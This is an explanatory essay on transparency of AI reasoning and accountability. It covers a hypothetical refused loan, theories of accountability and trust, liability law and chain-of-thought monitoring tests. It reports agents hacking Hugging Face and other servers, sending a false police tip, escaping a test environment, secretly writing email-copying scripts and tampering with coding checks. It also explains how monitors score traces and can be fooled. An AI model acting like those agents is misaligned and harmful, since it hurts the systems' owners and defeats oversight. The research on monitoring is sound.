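# Transparency of AI reasoning as a basis for accountability and public trust

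## What transparency, accountability and trust mean here

Transparency of AI reasoning means that a particular person or body can get information about how an AI system reached an answer or chose an action. It now matters in practice because these systems help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, sometimes after producing pages of intermediate text and exchanging messages with other software. Many researchers, lawyers and AI companies argue that nobody can hold the makers and users of these systems to account without seeing the reasoning. Critics reply that the visible text may not be the real reasoning, and that seeing it may lead people to trust the system more than it deserves. Both sides use terms that have several meanings.

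Calls for transparency in automated decisions go back to the 1970s, when lenders adopted automated credit scoring and people began to ask which factors had counted against them. The phrase "algorithmic transparency" dates from 2016, when Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska applied it to the algorithms that select digital news. They meant that the factors behind an algorithm's decisions should be visible to the people who use it, regulate it or live with its results. With a simple scoring formula, that could mean publishing the factors and their weights. Newer systems also produce intermediate steps that can be disclosed. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, much of the recent progress in AI has come from letting systems use computing power on such steps before they give a final answer. The steps are usually written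 in ordinary prose, so a decision can now come with something that looks like a train of thought.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Its developers build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and train it on an enormous number of examples instead of writing rules for each task. When the output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights". Later, the developers reward outputs they want and penalise the others. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, which nobody wrote by hand, so nobody can look up a line of code that explains a given answer.

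The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation, often a different one, that puts it to use.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Some developers show users only a "summarised" chain of thought, a second text that replaces the complete, or "raw", one. They do this partly because a competitor could use the raw text for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another.

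The vocabulary makes the technology sound somewhat better than it is. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical study of the words AI researchers choose, examines the earlier paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. That paper used "reasoning" to mean producing intermediate text before the solution and expressly left open whether the network was really reasoning, but its title omits this reservation. It is safest to treat a chain of thought as text whose relation to the answer still has to be established.

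An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools, such as a browser, code or other AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI because they act, directly affecting their surroundings and the systems they connect to. A person normally has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does damage, but an agent may already have taken a bad step by the time anyone reads about it.

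### A refused loan, and three things to look at

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's lending agent, which runs on a model licensed from a developer, reads her application and queries a credit agency's agent. That agent searches its files and replies with a low score and a note about two missed payments. The lending agent writes a long chain of thought, refuses the loan and sends her a short letter. No employee of the bank or the credit agency has read any of this. The missed payments may be hers or those of someone with a similar name.

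An investigator could look at a log of what the agents did, which would show the query, the reply and the refusal, with times and the identity of each agent. Casper and colleagues include traceable identity and auditability among their ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and both depend on this kind of record. The log is the most straightforward of the available kinds of evidence, but it doesn't include reasons. The investigator could not tell from it whether the low score, the missed payments or the applicant's postcode tipped the decision.

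A lending agent's chain of thought might reveal how it reached a decision. How much it helps depends on three properties that researchers distinguish. Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow the chain of thought. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought can be legible but unfaithful, for example if it discusses only missed payments when the applicant's postcode changed the decision. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's conduct, such as harmfulness, from what they can see. It doesn't require full faithfulness, because a chain of thought with large gaps may still reveal that the agent is treating one district worse than another. Researchers can test for these properties, with mixed results.

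The model's computation consists of the numbers that pass through the layers of the network as it produces each piece of text. These numbers contain everything that shaped the answer, including unwritten reasoning, which is computation the model does without putting it into text. People cannot understand the numbers unaided. Interpretability methods try to read them directly.

### Accountability as a relation

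"Accountability" has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The most useful narrow definition here comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor owes the account to, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, a journalist or a superior. In the loan case, it could be the applicant.

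Bovens divides the business of giving an account into stages:

1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, and often has to explain and justify it, particularly after a failure.
2. The forum questions the actor, both on whether the information is adequate and on whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum passes judgement, and consequences may follow.

Scholars have argued over whether the definition should include that last part, since reporting and debate alone could count as accountability. Bovens thinks it must include the possibility of sanctions, because that separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are good at getting things put right. Drawing on work on public services, Cranefield and Oren add that a fine is only one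 possible outcome. The bank might instead have to reconsider the application, compensate the applicant, or change its procedures to prevent the mistake from recurring.

Transparency helps a forum get information and question the actor, but it does not give the forum any power over the actor. The forum can use logs and chains of thought to learn what happened and to catch an actor whose story does not match the record. Bovens says transparency "is not enough", because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. If the bank posted every chain of thought on its website, but no applicant had a right to a reply and no regulator could order a correction, the bank would be transparent without being accountable to anyone.

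Bovens counts bad publicity among the possible consequences, and his example is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career fell apart during the proceedings against her. Disclosure can lead to this consequence but does not impose it by itself. Publicity hurts when journalists or voters pick up the information, ask about it and condemn what they find, and by then they are acting as a forum.

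All this assumes that the actor is a person or an organisation. In the loan case the obvious candidates are the bank, the credit agency and the developer, and the agents' reasoning is evidence in the accounts those firms give. Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for software agents to demand accounts from one another and to give them. The credit agency's agent might then have to justify its low score to the lending agent before any human got involved. But their work is a research agenda with some early sketches of solutions, and a company would still have to pay any fine.

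### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue that transparency is a relation between a system and a person in a given role, rather than a property of the system alone. On their account, a system is transparent to that person to the degree that its structure can provide answers to the role's legitimate questions, meaning those that arise from the person's rights, duties and responsibilities. They developed this definition using the case of an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They observe that "Why was the candidate rejected?", even when the refused applicant asks it, is a question about a whole process, of which the algorithm is only a part.

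A formal theory of transparency can reasonably leave out whether people understand the answers they receive, because an answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well. But accountability requires that understanding. A forum that receives ten thousand pages it cannot follow has no basis for asking questions. So transparency here means that information about an AI system is available to a named party in a form that party can understand and use.

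An explanation is narrower than transparency. It is an account, given to someone, of why a decision came out as it did. Either can exist without the other. The bank's letter might explain the decision as "insufficient credit history" while the applicant has no means of checking it. Or the developer might publish every weight in the model, which would explain nothing to her. Brännström and colleagues warn that the usual technical tools for generating explanations can produce satisfying ones with no basis in the actual decision process.

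Documents in this area define the same terms in conflicting ways. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability for "why". NTIA's *Information Flow*, from a US Commerce Department agency, follows much the same scheme. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) nearly reverses the last two, using interpretability for how the model works internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of how researchers document language models, treats interpretability as a quality of a model and explainability as the activity of explaining it to an audience. Even specialists confuse the terms, and *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) carries two notes, added after publication,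 that correct its own mix-up. Using "interpretability" only for the direct reading of a model's computation, and "explanation" only for what a person receives, avoids most of the confusion.

Brännström and colleagues take a useful distinction from Creel, who separates knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened when the program ran in a particular instance. With a simple credit formula, knowing the algorithm was nearly enough, since anyone could redo the sum. Nobody can redo a language model's computation by hand, so the details of the particular run matter more, including the log, the chain of thought and the computation behind one refusal.

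### Trust and trustworthiness

Companies and governments often justify transparency as a way to build trust. According to NIST's framework, for instance, transparency increases confidence in an AI system by promoting understanding. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that building trust is the wrong aim. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says, "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." Trust is an attitude or act of the person who trusts, whereas trustworthiness is a fact about the person or institution being judged.

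People can trust someone who is not trustworthy. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded hundreds of people of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His clients already trusted him, and trusting him more would only have made things worse. In O'Neill's view, the sensible aim is to place both trust and mistrust well, which means judging honesty, competence and reliability. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), the statistician David Spiegelhalter likewise told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that organisations should not be aiming to "increase trust".

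Competence and reliability apply to software fairly easily, since one can count how often a lending agent misjudges applicants. Honesty is harder to apply, because O'Neill treats deception as intentional and whether a language model has intentions is disputed. It is more workable to ask whether the reasons in the text are the ones that produced the answer, which is again the question of faithfulness.

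O'Neill (2002) doubts that openness alone does much good. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC radio lectures, she observed that reported trust had receded in the years when institutions pursued transparency hardest. This is weak evidence, since she argues in the same lectures that opinion polls record what people say about trust and not where they actually place it. Her better argument is that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that people who know their words will become public may shade the truth. She thinks people can place trust well when they have information that they can trace to a source, check and ask about, which is close to Bovens's questioning stage. She adds that the forum receiving the account needs enough time and experience to assess it.

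### Who needs to know what

If transparency is always transparency to someone, we need to list the parties in the loan case. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws on a typology by Weller, whose audiences are developers, users, society at large, and regulators or other overseers. The refused applicant fits awkwardly into this typology because the lending agent's user is the bank, which used it on her.

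| Party | What it would need to know |
|---|---|
| The applicant | That software made the decision; which facts counted against her and where they came from; whether they are correct; whom she can ask to correct them |
| The bank | What its agent sent and received; whether the agency's reply was reliable; whether the agent followed lending policy; whether its written reasons were the operative ones |
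| A regulator | Whether refusals across many applicants form an unlawful pattern; which firm was responsible for each step; whether the records are complete |
| The public | How widely lenders use such agents; how often the agents go wrong; what happens then; whether anyone independent has checked |

The applicant first needs to know that an AI system was involved. NTIA notes that people may not be aware of this, which can keep them from asserting their rights. Beyond that, she needs a few facts she can verify, and probably not a raw chain of thought. The regulator could find an unlawful pattern from outcomes alone, though it would need more to find the cause. The bank has the most use for the chain of thought and for tools that read the computation, because it has to decide whether to keep running the agent. The public mostly depends on summaries such as the system card, in which a developer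 reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A system card describes a model in general, however, and does not cover one bank's refusals.

Some of the answers may also be held by a different organisation. If the missed payments belong to someone else, the error is in the credit agency's files, and the lending agent's chain of thought could be complete, legible and faithful without showing it. Writing about recruitment software, Brännström and colleagues make the general point that once work is divided between organisations, the questions people can ask and the information that would answer them are divided too. The applicant deals with the bank, which may know no more about those two payments than what the agency's agent sent.

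## The argument that accountable AI must show its reasoning

The case for opening AI reasoning to inspection has a simple structure:

1. Holding someone to account often requires knowing why they acted as they did.
2. AI systems now take actions that call for such an account.
3. A system's reasoning is the best evidence of why it took an action.
4. The forum should therefore be able to inspect that reasoning.

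The first claim includes the word "often" because some accounts need no reasons. If a bank sends a payment late, its customer can demand compensation without asking about anyone's motives. The conclusion also depends on an assumption that advocates tend to leave out: that nothing more important, such as another customer's privacy or the developer's trade secrets, counts against letting the forum inspect the reasoning. Someone who rejects that assumption in a particular case could accept all three premises and still oppose inspection.

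### Guilt, conspiracy and the summer of 2026

The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make the argument in terms of criminal law in *Suspicious Minds*, a November 2026 essay for the online publication Lawfare. They write that AI "turned guilty" in the summer of 2026, and they list incidents involving rogue agents. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own systems, and others attacked the software service RubyGems. Anthropic's agents used security flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers and sent the police a false tip. Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment that another company ran and hacked several companies.

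O'Keefe and Winter call the Hugging Face attack a conspiracy. To prove conspiracy under US criminal law, the legal journal Just Security explains, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly joined an agreement to break the law and specifically intended the crime to happen. A record of the agents' actions could show that they coordinated, but it would be much weaker evidence of what they were trying to do. Their written reasoning could help show this, but investigators lose that help if developers build systems whose reasoning nobody can monitor. This is one way in which, as the essay's subtitle puts it, *Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability*.

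The vocabulary goes further than the law. Software has no legal personality, so prosecutors cannot charge an agent with conspiracy, and a court would probably treat the agent's reasoning as evidence about the people responsible. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier article that O'Keefe and Winter co-wrote, uses safer wording. It describes agents performing actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans". One can say that without deciding whether an agent has a mind or criminal intent.

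According to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled*, a newsletter that digests Lawfare's articles, the essay recommends that AI companies agree more formally on a minimum level of chain-of-thought monitorability and advance capabilities only if monitoring stays intact. O'Keefe and Winter credit the leading developers with trying to preserve monitorability so far, and they mention recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But they think monitorability is declining while capabilities advance quickly, and that policy may have to become more aggressive. The incidents they list establish that agents do harmful things, but not whether reading the agents' reasoning would have explained or prevented those things.

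### What reasons add to outcomes

Reasons distinguish accidents from deliberate wrongs. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, because society mostly reserves punishment for people who broke the law deliberately. The false police tip could be a mistake by someone who believed it or a crime by someone who knew it was false, and the police would receive the same words in either case. An agent that thought the police department was part of a test would be a third case, and its developer would need to make a different fix.

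Some people think talk of intent is out of place here. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, says there is little evidence that agents in cases like Hugging Face act of their own volition. An investigator can set that dispute aside and ask whether the agent was pursuing the harm, had noticed it as a side effect, or had missed it. Companies' statements often blur these distinctions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's August report on the incident as calling the models' actions "unintended". The word describes what OpenAI wanted and leaves open what the agents were trying to do.

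A company's criminal liability can also depend on state of mind. In *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law*, Huq reports an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. The company may escape criminal liability if nobody can establish the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. The system's chain of thought would not establish either by itself, but it might if staff had read similar reasoning before and kept using the system. Companies therefore have an incentive not to read their agents' reasoning, because doing so could give them knowledge that makes them liable. Rules that base liability on what a company should have known weaken this incentive.

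Knowing an AI's reasons also helps divide the blame. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a scheme by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, who traces responsibility through five layers of human choice: the objective the developer sets, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken after release. The lending agent's refusal letter would look the same whether the agent invented its own rule about postcodes or followed a bank instruction to refuse anyone with two missed payments. In the first case, the trouble probably lies in the agent's training, while in the second, the bank has to defend its instruction.

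Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that a California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The company can still dispute causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. These disputes are about who contributed what to the harm, and the system's reasoning is one source of evidence.

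To prevent a failure from recurring, a developer needs to know its cause. On the day Lawfare published the essay, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so checking outcomes alone would have revealed nothing to fix. Even with the fullest access to the model, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about the cause. It suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads, but the Hindustan Times reports that the company says it is uncertain.

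Finally, a person needs to know the reason for a decision before she can dispute it. In *The Glass Box Paradox*, the law professor Farahany (2025) asks her students to imagine a graduate in debt. One AI system rejects her job application in 0.3 seconds, another turns her down for a flat, and a third marks her as a high risk for health insurance, all without explanation. She can only complain that the results seem unfair. If the landlord's system had relied on somebody else's eviction, she could quickly prove the mistake, but only if someone told her about it.

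### How far the premises hold

Courts sometimes find the necessary intent without looking at the machine's reasons. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) discusses two cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without his further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against the carmaker over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. Ballard Spahr concludes that the law supports liability whether one blames rogue AI or human hubris.

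These precedents fit the 2026 incidents less well than that conclusion suggests. The court in *Morris* required proof that the defendant intended the unauthorised access, though not the damage, and he had designed his program to get into other people's computers. A developer whose agent escapes from a test can deny intending even the access. The need for reasons is therefore strong in criminal law and in repair, but weak where a statute makes someone liable for deciding to run the program.

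AI systems now clearly take actions that call for an account. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. It warns that AI now produces verdicts faster than anyone can question them. A Just Security article on the secrecy of national-security decisions argues that AI is making it even harder to confirm that the executive meets its duty to justify what it does. In both settings, officials must account for a process that took place partly inside an AI system.

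The claim about best evidence is the most vulnerable of the three, because an investigator can sometimes infer an aim from behaviour alone. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes two measures for doing this. "Agency" is the gap between the highest and lowest probability of an event that the system's choices could have produced. The "intention quotient" is how far up that range its actual choices put the probability, as a fraction of the whole range. Suppose a self-driving car could have made a collision anywhere from 5% to 85% likely, and its choices made it 77% likely. Its agency is 0.80, and its intention quotient is (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 0.9. High values on both are evidence that the car was aiming for the collision, and an investigator can calculate them without reading its reasoning.

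This approach needs a probabilistic model of the surroundings. Engineers can build one for a pedestrian crossing, but it is hard to see how they would build one for an agent with a web browser and a vague instruction. For such agents, the written reasoning may well be the richest evidence available. Korbak et al. (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when AI systems "think" in human language, people can monitor the text for an intent to misbehave. They add that this will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other methods. Their argument supports the more modest premise that the reasoning is good evidence, and sometimes the best, when it reflects what the system did.

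### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute that inspecting a system is enough to hold it accountable. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. For example, disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it, a company can bury important facts among irrelevant ones, and a person can look at code or data without understanding what it does. Systems also change, so what an inspector saw in March may not explain a decision in June. Ananny and Crawford would examine the whole system of people, institutions and software instead of looking inside the algorithm. In the loan case, that would include the credit files, the bank's lending policy and whoever decided that no employee had to read refusals.

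Crawford has since used the phrase "accountability laundering", which Fortune (2026) borrowed when asking who was responsible for that summer's incidents. Disclosure could contribute to this if an organisation publishes its records as a substitute for answering questions about them. The psychologist Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, sees a similar danger in human review. A reviewer may be present without exercising any judgement, especially under time pressure, and explanations help only when they are easy enough to check and the reviewer has a reason to check them.

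The natural reply is that inspection was only meant to supply information, and Bovens's account of accountability treats questioning, judgement and consequences as further stages. This reply works for a regulator with trained staff and the power to order corrections, because better evidence lets it use powers it already has. It doesn't defend proposals that require only publication. Ananny and Crawford are also right that the lending agent's reasoning is only part of the explanation, since it would not show why the bank bought the agent.

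### Accuracy, and the opacity of people

In medicine, it can be reasonable to use a treatment without knowing how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out not to help. London concludes that it matters more whether careful tests have shown an AI system to be accurate and reliable at a particular task than whether anyone can explain it.

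A model can do well on a test and still be dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, describes models trained on hospital records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered them. London can correctly answer that the hospital should have tested the system for its intended use, but someone first has to suspect what the test should look for. The researchers suspected this problem because one of the models was readable.

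London's position is strongest for a narrow task that a system repeats many times and whose results somebody can check, such as reading a scan. It is weaker for refusing loans, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. An agent improvising a one-off task has no track record at that task. Even an excellent average doesn't show whether a particular decision was right, since a lender that is right 98% of the time may still have been wrong about one applicant.

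Openness can be justified for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *How (and how not) to fix AI*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, accepts transparency requirements for risk scores in criminal justice, arguing that courts should face the highest possible scrutiny. It concedes that these requirements may not reveal much about how advanced machine learning works.

Another objection is that human decisions are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues suspect a double standard. A judge explains a ruling in terms of facts, beliefs and aims. Nobody asks her to describe her neurons, and the reasons she gives may leave out prejudices she doesn't know she has. Zerilli and colleagues think that it is unreasonable to demand a deeper explanation from a machine, and that the kind of reasons people give should usually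 be enough.

This objection is persuasive against publishing a model's weights. It is weaker against requiring readable reasoning, because a chain of thought resembles the reasons people ordinarily give. Human decision-makers are also subject to safeguards that software lacks. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer, colleagues know her habits, and fear of losing her job may restrain her. Her prejudices affect the applicants she handles, whereas one flawed model can refuse people at fifty banks at the same time. Where these differences matter, they justify a stricter standard for AI. Where the human process is just as opaque and widespread, the objection still holds, and the sensible response may be to ask more of the humans.

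### Liability without reasons

A government could make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause, instead of requiring them to show the systems' reasoning. DT Next's *Product liability*, a newspaper editorial, explains this rule, called strict liability, with the example of a tiger. If it bites a neighbour, its owner is responsible, however well he trained or guarded it. The same rule covers activities such as storing toxic chemicals, and lawmakers applied it to early aviation. Under strict liability for AI, an injured person would not need to understand a neural network, and companies would have a financial reason to prevent harm by whatever means work, including means that no regulator has thought of.

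Other proposals stop short of full strict liability. *Humans are the real AI risk*, a trade commentary in SC Media, would hold vendors responsible for known and foreseeable failures they chose not to address, and organisations responsible for giving agents excessive permissions. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves much as a person does in committing an intentional tort or a crime. An article from the Institute for Law & AI would make it easier for people injured by agents to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, but courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding on carelessness and cause.

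Some form of outcome liability is probably better than making the victim study a chain of thought when the harm is a hacked server or a physical injury. It works less well when the harm depends on the reason for the act. A tiger bite is an injury regardless of why the tiger bit, but a refused loan wrongs the applicant only if the refusal was mistaken or unlawful. Statistics across thousands of refusals can reveal discrimination, and they may be enough to decide a regulator's case but not an individual applicant's. Ramakrishnan's test can run into the same difficulty, because some conduct resembles an intentional wrong only when the reason for it is known.

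Strict liability would also give the companies their own reasons to keep and read the AI's reasoning. If the applicant recovers her loss from the bank, the bank will want to know whether to pursue the credit agency or the developer, and its insurer will want to know whether the problem is likely to recur. But the companies might settle privately and tell nobody else. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, including those from wartime targeting.

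### When one AI system answers to another

So far a person has always received the account. In the loan case, however, the credit agency's agent reports to the lending agent, and people see only the refusal. If the lending agent asks why the score is low and checks the answer, it acts as a forum in a limited sense. It can question every reply and read ten thousand pages in the time a clerk needs for one. But it cannot fine the credit agency or correct its files, and can at most disregard the score, if the bank allows it.

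A human forum now has both the credit agent's reasons and the lending agent's grounds for accepting them to inspect. A third agent could audit the lending agent, but someone would then have to check whether the auditor was reliable. If all three run on the same model, they may accept the same bad reason. The chain of checks has to end with a person or institution that checks some of the judgements directly and can change what the agents do.

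Long chains of agents make this much harder. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that distributes a task across thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Every agent may have reasoned sensibly from what it received. Suppose the first agent writes that two missed payments "may belong to a person with a similar name", and the next passes on only "two missed payments". The lending agent can't recover the doubt from the shorter message, however well it reasons. The best evidence is then the agents' reasoning together with the messages they exchanged.

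Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose a legal response to the problem. They would classify AI systems by the danger they pose and by whether an owner can answer for them, somewhat as medieval English law classified dogs and wild animals. An injured person could then go to the owner without tracing the work of a thousand subagents. This would help the applicant, who can identify her bank, but the bank still wouldn't know which agent left out the doubt.

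### What has to be true

The argument for inspection holds only if the visible reasoning reflects what produced the action, and experiments have found that it sometimes does not. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a blog post by a researcher at the Social Science Research Council, quotes OpenAI's claim that a hidden chain of thought lets it "read the mind" of a model, provided that the text is faithful and legible. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile and that developers' design decisions can affect it, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

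The forum must also be able to read the reasoning in a reasonable time, using whatever experts or software it has. This requires someone to have preserved the reasoning. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must preserve. A company could report an incident on time and have no evidence left for an investigator to examine.

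The text must also reach someone who can act on it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* objects that users generally get only a sanitised summary, and treats this as a decision about who may inspect AI systems. In the loan case, the developer may hold the raw chain of thought, while the bank must give the applicant an answer and only a regulator can order the bank to change its practice.

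## How written reasoning is read and tested

A chain of thought is evidence about a decision only if writing it influenced the decision. For hard tasks, there is good reason to think it did.

### Why models write things down

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer produces each word or piece of a word by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, and no layer can send its results back to an earlier one during that pass. A calculation with too many consecutive steps therefore can't be completed in one pass. The model can still complete it by writing down an intermediate result, much as people do when they multiply four-digit numbers on paper, because the text it writes becomes input for the next word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak and colleagues, describes this text as a form of working memory.

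In the loan case, the lending agent could probably react to two missed payments in a single pass. To compare eighteen months of irregular income with the repayments on three debts, it would probably have to write out subtotals, and a reader could find a mistake in them.

This argument implies only that some of the reasoning for hard tasks appears in the text, and other reasoning may still happen without being written down. People may also fail to understand what the model writes, since it could use words with meanings of its own. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do, because the models learned from human writing.

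Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". They distinguish this propensity to think out loud from a necessity to do so, and say it is unclear which explains monitoring's successes so far. A propensity is less dependable, because a change in training could remove it without making the model less capable.

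### From a trace to an alert

To monitor an AI system's reasoning, the developer or deployer stores a trace, which contains the chain of thought and usually the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. A second model, the monitor, reads the trace with instructions on what to look for, such as signs of cheating, and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. It may block the action or replace it with a safer one, and it may send the trace to a person, who decides whether anything is wrong.

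Any of these steps can fail. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) write that OpenAI has said its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the incident shows that readable reasoning is no help if no one has set up a monitor to read it. Davies and Bearman also warn that a monitor can be too easily persuaded by biased reasoning in a chain of thought, even when the agent is not trying to deceive anyone.

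### Three kinds of test

To test how well a monitor works, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer. The answer is easy to establish if the question is whether an agent deleted a file, but hard if the question is why it refused a loan. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues developed three ways to get such cases. OpenAI's December 2025 summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, lists 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total.

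- **Intervention tests** change one thing and ask whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. In a simple version, researchers add "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D" to a multiple-choice question. In a more realistic one, they add a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms, or store a user's gender in the model's memory and ask for financial advice.
- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few valid solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer, and if the model gets it right, the monitor has to find at least one of them in the text.
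- **Outcome-property tests** use conduct that researchers can verify independently. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program nevertheless passes the checks, the model must have tampered with them. The monitor has to say whether it cheated.

An intervention test would suit the loan case. The bank could submit the same application with two different postcodes and, if the decisions differed, check whether a monitor could find the reason in the chain of thought.

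### The score

Guan and colleagues measure monitorability with a number called g-mean². It combines the true-positive rate, which is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate, which is the share of cases without the property that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

A monitor with true-positive and true-negative rates of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, the product of the two. One that flags everything has rates of 1 and 0, so it scores 0. Random guessing scores 0.25.

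Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If one trace in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Other common measures change when the behaviour becomes rarer, even if the monitor is no worse at spotting it, which would make it hard to compare a model that often cheats with one that seldom does. Using g-mean² avoids this problem because neither of its two rates depends on how common the behaviour is.

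In the outcome-property tests, the score is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. The process tests have no reliable negatives, because a model may use the right theorem and then make an arithmetic error. For these tests, Guan and colleagues set the true-negative rate to 1, so the score depends only on the true-positive rate.

Intervention tests need a more complicated version because researchers cannot tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model guesses among four options and picks D 25% of the time. When given a hint pointing to D, it follows the hint in 80% of cases and guesses in the rest, so it picks D 85% of the time. Researchers see only the 25% and the 85%. The hint must account for at least the 60-point difference, or about 71% (60/85) of the D answers given with the hint. A monitor receives the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least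 that share. The researchers then multiply its sensitivity by the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one for responses with the hint and one for responses without it.

This is lenient. In the example, the hint caused 80/85, or about 94%, of the D answers, so a monitor could get a perfect score while missing a quarter of them. The leniency shrinks when the model rarely gives the target answer without the hint, and Guan and colleagues recommend choosing such tasks.

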